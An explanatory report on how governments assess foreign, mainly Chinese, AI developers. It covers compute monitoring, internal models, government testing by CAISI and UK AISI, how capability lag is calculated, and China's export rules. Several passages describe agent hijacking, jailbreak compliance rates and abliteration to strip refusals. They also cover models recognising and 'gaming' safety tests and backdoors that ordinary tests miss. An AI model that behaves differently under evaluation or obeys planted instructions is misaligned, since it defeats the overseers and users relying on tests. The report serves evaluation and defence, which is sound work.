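# How governments learn about AI developers in other countries

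## What do governments want to know about foreign AI developers, and why is it hard to find out?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These programs learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text and software, answer scientific questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability reached at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Governments have reasons to follow all of these companies, because a model that helps an office write software can also help an army plan or a criminal break into a network. But a government's legal powers reach mainly the companies on its own territory. Most of what it would like to know about the others is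 stored on private computers in another country, whose government may not want to share it.

Governments have incomplete information even about AI developers in their own countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test their most advanced models, and least about the systems that companies use only internally. It acknowledges that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Much of the remaining difficulty arises because the most important stages of building a model leave the fewest outward signs.

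### What outsiders can see as a model takes shape

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips, electrical power or arithmetic operations. The first stage of training, pre-training, uses the most compute, as the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

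A large data centre is hard to hide completely. It needs many specialised components besides AI chips, and suppliers' records could reveal a hidden site, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sketches an intelligence unit for an imagined national AI project. The unit would monitor data centres' energy use through grid data and track chip smuggling. Counting a developer's chips gives a rough ceiling on what it could train, but does not show whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that methods relying on a site's total power draw fail once other power-hungry work shares the building. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters.

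A developer's methods leave almost no trace for outsiders to observe. After pre-training, the developer refines the raw model using selected examples and rewards for good answers, tests it, and repeats the process. This stage, called post-training, increasingly accounts for recent gains, as does letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. An observer who tracks only the size of training runs will therefore miss much of the progress.

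Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's permission, is a partial exception. To distil a rival's online model, a developer has to query it on the rival's own servers. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) said in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models. The visibility of distillation must depend on its scale. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. So few queries would presumably go unnoticed among ordinary traffic, though copying a broad range of abilities should take far more.

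An internal model is one that a developer has trained but not released. The developer can start using it as soon as training ends, before anyone outside has heard of it. Outsiders usually learn what a model can do at about the time of its release, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether companies assess internal models in the same way as released ones. Anthropic's Mythos is a rare case in which some details of internal use are public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects Anthropic's disclosures that its staff used the model widely during the later stages of development and that a preview version brought them a mean fourfold gain in productivity. A foreign government would have struggled to establish any of this without those disclosures.

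Charnock and colleagues also point to models that companies sell while using them internally for sensitive work, such as generating training data or writing the next model's code. A government that buys access to such a model can measure what it does, but cannot tell from that access whether the developer is using it to build a successor, or with how much compute.

Release comes last and takes two main forms. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through an online service, or not at all. A foreign government can run an open-weight model on its own machines without asking the developer, and can remove the safeguards to see what the model does without them. The provider of a closed model can see a tester's questions, refuse the tester as a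 customer, or change the model from one week to the next. The provider also sells a system built around the model, often with filters that block dangerous answers. When an answer is blocked, the tester can't tell whether the model could have given it.

Outsiders can therefore get a rough view of construction and a good view of some products, but they see little of what happens in between. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, meaning that what a company does with its models privately determines what it later sells and when. The products may also understate what the company has. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. One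 interviewee explained that a company would keep a large model private and sell cheaper models distilled from it, because releasing the large model would be uneconomic and would invite distillation by others. The incentive is real, although these are only a few people's guesses about what companies will do.

### Which facts serve which decisions

Governments do not need to know everything about a foreign developer, and what they need depends on what they have to decide.

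| What a government may want to know | Decisions that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities of released models | Procurement; cyber defence; advice to businesses that use the models |
| Capabilities of internal models | Defence planning; warning of attacks that no released model could support |
| Compute | Export controls on chips, and whether they are working |
| Methods, including distillation | Whether chip controls can slow a rival; protection of domestic models |
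| Security against theft | Warning that a third state or a criminal group could obtain the model |
| Safety practice | Market access; negotiation of common rules; preparation for accidents |
| Military use and state direction | Defence planning; sanctions; procurement bans; negotiation |

Most officials ask first about capability, which can be measured in two ways that can lead to different conclusions. One is the capability lag, the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's on a stated measure. In June 2026 The Cipher Brief reported that Chinese open models were three to six months behind the best American ones by some assessments, and closer to seven by those of the research group Epoch AI. The other is absolute capability, or what a model can do regardless of how it compares with others. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues for the absolute measure.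 It says that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better, and that rankings encourage complacency when the lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

That argument seems right for anyone defending a network, but it works less well for diplomacy or for export controls, which are meant to preserve a lead. When reporters asked US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent why talks with China on AI were possible at all, he answered that "we are in the lead". A government that negotiates on that basis has to know whether it is true, and the published figures cover only released models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real gap could be smaller or larger, because outsiders see so little of the models China does not release.

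Governments also want early warning of foreign advances, and better collection is only part of the answer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in early 2025, American technology shares fell sharply and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". The model's headline training cost is still disputed. A researcher at the think tank IAPS observed that many policymakers seemed to be caught completely off guard, even though some open sources had noted the company's importance months before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites later analysis suggesting that a simple extrapolation of existing trends would have predicted the model's performance. The evidence was public, but few people with authority had read it or knew how to interpret it.

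Misjudging such evidence could have serious consequences. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise at the research organisation RAND. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work) within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI itself and asked for government support. The participants found that they had to judge the technical claims in both cases. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, so a wrong estimate of the Chinese programme would have directly affected it. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive measures and were ready to cut short the government's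 normal procedures.

Military use raises a different difficulty, because military advantage may not depend on having the better model. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argued in The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to operational data and command systems. Tests of a model do not measure how quickly or how well a military does this. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) accordingly asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American and foreign security establishments have adopted AI.

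State direction is even harder to assess because it depends on intentions. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and government. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all four, with AGI becoming a higher priority. The two accounts would support rather different American policies, and benchmark scores can't show which is more accurate.

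Even when buyers have a foreign model in hand and officials know a good deal about it, the government may not know where in its own economy the model is running. Anyone can download an open-weight model without telling the developer or the government. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee also recalls the case of the telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay for its removal.

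Outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to publish about their safety practices and their security against theft. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Foreign officials can read and compare these promises, but they can't tell from the frameworks whether staff keep them. Companies also have good reason not to publish weaknesses in their security.

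### Five ways of finding out

Governments have five broad ways to fill these gaps.

1. They can test released models. In the United States this is the work of CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examines American and Chinese models.
2. They can turn to companies at home. Consulted access is information, or use of a model, that a company gives because a government asks; compelled access is what a company must give under a law or a binding order. Either may include pre-release testing, in which officials examine a model before it becomes generally available.
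3. They can regulate foreign companies that sell in the domestic market, and make documents or tests a condition of selling there.
4. They can make agreements with other states, whether to pool findings with allies or to exchange declarations and inspections with rivals.
5. They can collect intelligence, from human sources and through national technical means: a state's own satellites, signals interception and other sensors, which need no cooperation from the state under observation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told US intelligence agencies to give foreign AI priority.

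Domestic AI companies can also help governments learn about foreign developers. Officials with access to these companies' models can see what frontier AI can currently do and use that to judge claims about foreign models. The companies also know some things about the foreign developers, such as which accounts have tried to distil their models.

A developer's estimate of its lead and a record of distillation attempts are not substitutes for each other. The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI employee Katrina Mulligan, the company had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of the competition. DeepSeek's progress then surprised many people who follow the field. OpenAI could measure its own models precisely, but it had to judge its competitors' models by what they had made public. A record of distillation attempts shows that somebody in China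 wanted a capability, but little about what they built with it.

### Foreign to whom?

Most of the public evidence concerns US efforts to learn about Chinese developers, and the United States is in an unusual position. Several frontier developers are subject to its laws, and companies in China, its main rival, publish the weights of many of their best models. By contrast, the most advanced American models are closed, so Chinese officials cannot download their weights and examine them.

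For nearly every country other than the United States and China, the leading developers are all foreign. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, that its AI companies trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and that its governments have limited awareness of progress there. A European government that asks a domestic company for a point of comparison therefore gets one that is already out of date, and many countries have no such company to ask. Governments in this position can test products that are on sale and, if their market is big enough, set conditions for selling in it. Beyond that, they depend on what American and Chinese companies and governments are willing to share.

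## How much can a government learn by testing the models that foreign developers release?

Any government with capable staff and enough specialised chips can test the open-weight models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai). In the United States, this is the job of CAISI, a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page on the center, its mandate covers the capabilities of "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and any backdoors in them.

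### What a tester can do with the weights

When CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, it downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it sent nothing to Zhipu's online service, where the results might have differed, especially on security. Zhipu therefore never saw the questions. A test loses much of its value once a developer can train on it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that the developer also can't alter or withdraw the downloaded copy. A tester can test the same model again a year later with harder questions, and can run it on machines with no outside connection.

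Testers who run a model themselves can lower its scores by running it badly. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Zhipu serves to its own customers, and reproduced two of Zhipu's published results to make sure that neither the compression nor a configuration error was lowering the scores. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Zhipu had supplied. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

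Removing an open-weight model's safeguards is cheap. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a technique called abliteration edits the weights to suppress the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. A tester can also retrain the model on examples of a task, which may bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss. If the model does the task well after a handful of examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Criminals and hostile states can do all of this too, so a defender would want to know what the altered model can do.

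The published tests mostly don't try to draw out a model's full capability. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models, and thinks its results probably understate that performance slightly. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI's testers got past this by asking again a few times. It seems safest to treat both institutes' scores as the minimum the models can do.

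Testers can learn less about a model when they don't have its weights. Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the weights were due. The two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark (a standard set of tests) of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models.

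### What CAISI has found

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

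DeepSeek did far worse on security. Agents built on its most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them, a failure known as agent hijacking. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets round a model's refusals), the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Some readers will discount these numbers because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the findings with the partisan words "American AI dominates".

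CAISI has also published results less favorable to American companies. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one of two mathematics benchmarks, by 93.1% to 91.8%. It did much worse on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, scoring 40% against 73.5%. CAISI also asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

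In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American model in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. In September 2025, CAISI had found that an American model matched DeepSeek's best for 35% less. That finding held for about seven months.

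| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
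| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All domains | CAISI's overall score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI set it ten tasks in exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it. The 12-fold figure for DeepSeek therefore describes one company's models from 2025, although CNAS still cited it in June 2026 as one reason to treat Chinese AI as a threat.

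In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University built around flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier in July, so gaps of a few points don't mean much. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it in 20 on average. The institutes also tested K3 in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so that one success shows what K3 might do to a small, badly protected company but is weak evidence of what it could do to a well-defended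 one.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap again. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company trained it specifically for security work and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. NIST has since added an item on GLM-5.3 to its list of updates, and the House committee cites NIST's judgement that the model is the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

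Other governments can run such tests too. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### How a test score becomes a lag in months

The eight-month figure for V4 Pro comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If students take exams of different difficulty, their raw marks aren't comparable. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

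It starts with a grid that has a row for each model, a column for each task, and a success or failure in each cell. It then gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid. CAISI gives equal weight to its five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. A model doesn't have to attempt every task, because the other models' results already show how hard the tasks are. This let CAISI place Kimi K3 using one benchmark and fill in V4 Pro's cyber score from a sample of the tasks.

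CAISI converts the abilities into points, and on its scale a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. (More exactly, 400 points multiply the odds by ten.) Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so:

new odds = old odds × 3^(difference in points / 200)

A model that solves a task 25% of the time has odds of 25 to 75, or one third. Each 200-point gain in ability triples the odds, so a model 200 points stronger has odds of 1 and solves the task 50% of the time. Another 200 points raise the odds to 3 and the success rate to 75%, and 200 more raise them to 9 and 90%. Equal gains in ability therefore add less and less to the percentage as a model nears the top of a test. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

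CAISI converts the gap in points to months by plotting each model's score against its release date. For each country, it draws a straight line through the models that scored higher than all of that country's earlier ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or how long ago the American line reached the Chinese line's current level. One can also estimate a single model's lag by finding an American model with the same score. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

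American models have improved less steadily than a straight line suggests. If GPT-5 stood near 800 points in August 2025, American models took about six months to gain the next 200 (Opus 4.6, in February 2026) and about two to gain another 260 (GPT-5.5, in April). An extra 200 points for V4 Pro would therefore have cut its lag from eight months to about two. CAISI's stated margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, is equivalent to less than a month of lag. But that margin covers only chance variation on the tasks CAISI chose, and choosing different tasks could easily change the score by more.

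### Is eight months the right figure?

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to report. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the difference. However, CAISI illustrates the disagreement with a chart that sets DeepSeek's benchmarks beside only those of its own on which V4 Pro trails. Its advance commitment therefore guards against selective reporting in the overall score but not in the chart.

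Results on the unpublished benchmarks are harder to argue about. V4 Pro came close to Opus 4.6 on the public software benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified (74% against 79%), but fell well short on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language (44% against 60%). DeepSeek could have tuned its model to the public tests, or public test questions could have entered its training data. But PortBench may just happen to measure something that V4 Pro is bad at, and nobody outside CAISI can check, because only CAISI has the tasks. There was a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2, which Zhipu placed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability but CAISI found significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Finding the same discrepancy at two companies makes tuning more plausible, though a quirk in PortBench would also affect both models.

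Keeping the questions secret still seems the right choice, because a developer can prepare for a published test. But secrecy means outsiders cannot check whether CAISI's tests are fair, and CAISI belongs to a department whose head announces the results as national victories. UK AISI offers a partial check, since it has its own tasks and less of a stake in the American lead. On 70 short cyber tasks, it found V4 Pro comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model five months older. In the simulated company network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

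V4 Pro's results also do not fit a single overall score, which assumes one kind of ability and so implies that the stronger of two models has the better chance on every task. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience but trailed it badly in cyber work and abstract reasoning. The overall score therefore depends on how much each domain counts, and abstract reasoning, measured by one benchmark, made up a fifth of it. CAISI left that domain out when it assessed GLM-5.2 in July, which may explain part of the apparent improvement from eight months behind to six. Eight months seems a fair estimate of the lag on long and unfamiliar tasks but too high for mathematics and science.

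### Why the published estimates differ

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, four domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
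| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published in December, gives a still shorter estimate. It uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how long open-weight models take to match a score that a closed model has already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

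Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag is compatible with the six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch measured hacking ability, where Chinese models have tended to be weakest, while Raschka used an index of general ability. Epoch also published on 16 October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. The date affects the estimate considerably, because a lag grows daily until the trailing side releases a better model, then drops suddenly.

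GLM-5.2's distance from the best American model also depends on whether Mythos Preview counts, since Anthropic limited access to it but sold Opus 4.8 to anyone. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

Percentage estimates can cause more confusion. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On CAISI's scale, a rise from 50% to 53% on a task equals about 20 points, while a rise from 96% to 99% equals about 260. Top models now score above 90% on many public tests, and at that level models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability.

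Measuring the trend over several years is harder still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of all dates, because old benchmarks are too easy to separate the newest models and new ones are too hard to separate older models. Item response theory handles this better than a simple average, provided that enough models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. Using its own tasks, UK AISI found that the cyber lag of open-weight models narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. This is decent evidence that they are catching up, though the trend may not last. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

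UK AISI treats the lag as the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before attackers can download something similar without the safeguards. On this view, a few months' difference in the lag matters less than what the models can do. The House committee says Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cyber work. Its evidence is that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model comparable at building exploits to Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six, but anyone can now download an ability that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

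Models well behind the frontier can also do damage. The committee describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which the attacker, according to public reports, used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### What the tests can miss

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never showing such awareness to nearly the level of American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the test scenario was probably fictional. This threatens tests of safety and honesty more than tests of ability, since a model has little obvious reason to fail a mathematics problem on purpose. The House committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how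 Chinese models behave. The clearest case is a model with a backdoor, which would answer normally until it met a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't include the trigger would see nothing wrong.

### Late reports and the 72-hour proposal

In CNAS's *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, assesses seven Chinese developers and argues that the American government has hardly begun to study them. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models. Remler complains that all of them came out weeks or months after the models' release, and after the technical work was complete. The assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after the model's release. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a weaker example of the delay, because CAISI tested that model in April and published its assessment on 1 May.

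CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and a report on China's AI industry every six months. It also wants the Energy Department to run a classified programme of adversarial testing, which could examine weapons questions that a public report can't discuss. A Chinese translation of *Red Lines*, published on the business site 虎嗅网 as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), adds that the 72-hour assessments would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking. Its editors introduce the original as a product of confrontational thinking, and regard the talk of security threats as lobbying for measures to hold China back.

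CAISI has become faster in some cases since June. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and NIST (2026) published it nine days later. The Kimi K3 results took a week, but they covered only a selection of cyber tests and had a wide margin of error. A 72-hour deadline would therefore reduce the quality of assessments. In that time a tester could probably establish whether a model is dangerous enough to warrant an urgent warning, but not how many months behind it is. A short notice followed by a full assessment a month later would serve defenders better than either alone.

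Chinese developers' release habits make the first days after a launch more valuable for testing. Moonshot and Zhipu now tend to offer a model as an online service first and publish the weights 11 to 14 days later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, for example, and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A 72-hour assessment would be ready before anyone could download such a model. Testers would have to use the developer's own service, where the developer could see their questions, but network defenders would have more than a week to prepare.

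## What can still be learned when foreign developers keep their best models closed?

The two-week wait between a Chinese model's launch and the release of its weights is the mildest form of closure. A developer can also offer a model only as an online service, restrict it to users in its own country, or keep it for its own staff. Chinese companies now do all of these, and each limits what an outside government can learn in a different way.

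MiniMax, a Shanghai company, launched its M4 model on 3 December 2026 and plans to release the weights some weeks later, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). Until then, foreign testers can use only the company's online service. This mostly delays their work, though they may also have to repeat some of it because the released weights may differ from the version they tested. Zhipu, for example, strengthened GLM-5.3's safeguards before releasing the weights.

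Developers sometimes never release a model's weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without them in mid-November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Testers can still measure such a model, though less well, for as long as its developer is willing to give them access. They don't get a copy to keep, examine internally or test again next year.

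A government can't measure a capability that a foreign developer reserves for domestic users. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and will provide them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. A foreign tester who downloads M4 will therefore examine a weakened model. Chinese officials have the same problem with Anthropic's Mythos, which was still available only to selected American organisations in July.

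Outsiders may not even know that an internal model exists. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) describes a separate MiniMax model, MIM, that broke several ciphers and is available only to vetted researchers. CoinLab, a cryptocurrency news site, is not a strong source. Ma, writing in the state-run Global Times, says M4 itself broke the ciphers. A foreign government has no test that would show which account is right.

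### Is China closing its models?

As recently as March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, concluded that China had gone "all in" on open AI. Most Chinese developers published their models' weights, and other people had built over 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The paper left open whether Chinese developers preferred openness or were using it to cope with a shortage of chips. The difference matters for forecasts because a company that is open out of necessity may stop publishing weights once it has enough chips.

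Signs of a change came soon afterwards, in May, when Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered scheme. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models could not be released publicly or could be offered only within China. The scheme was not government policy, but an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of it.

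The government's own discussions went further in some respects. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, the Commerce Ministry led meetings in June and early July with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu). They discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, closed and open, including unreleased ones. Officials also talked about making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The report relies on three anonymous sources, who did not know whether or when the limits would take effect.

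Ten days later, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". China also released a plan to promote its open-source models abroad (Tan 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers thought the speech settled the matter, but Webster points out that Xi's next point was about security and control, and that the phrase on open source comes from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed.

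Webster also discusses what might lead the Communist Party to stop open releases. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to do so than dissidents using the models to organise, which is a common theory. Webster doubts that theory because the strongest models can need millions of dollars of hardware and the state already watches the platforms on which dissidents would have to reach people. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego made a similar argument to Shen (2026), that as open-weight models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

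The first formal rules came in October. In Announcement No. 48, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Since 16 October, companies have had to register transfers of these technologies and state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts large models that reach 10²⁶ operations of compute or 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's ten most capable.

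Despite that headline about an "AI ban" shaking the world, the draft is much milder than the July talks suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or anything already public. Future open releases would get automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), and the ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that approval would be more or less immediate. The restrictions would apply to a company that installs an unpublished top model on someone else's computers abroad or sells the rights to it.

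A foreign tester would therefore notice little difference at first. But companies would need licences to release new models above the thresholds, and officials could stop granting them. In October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that two companies had already registered and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, so the promised release of its weights will be an early test of how the system works.

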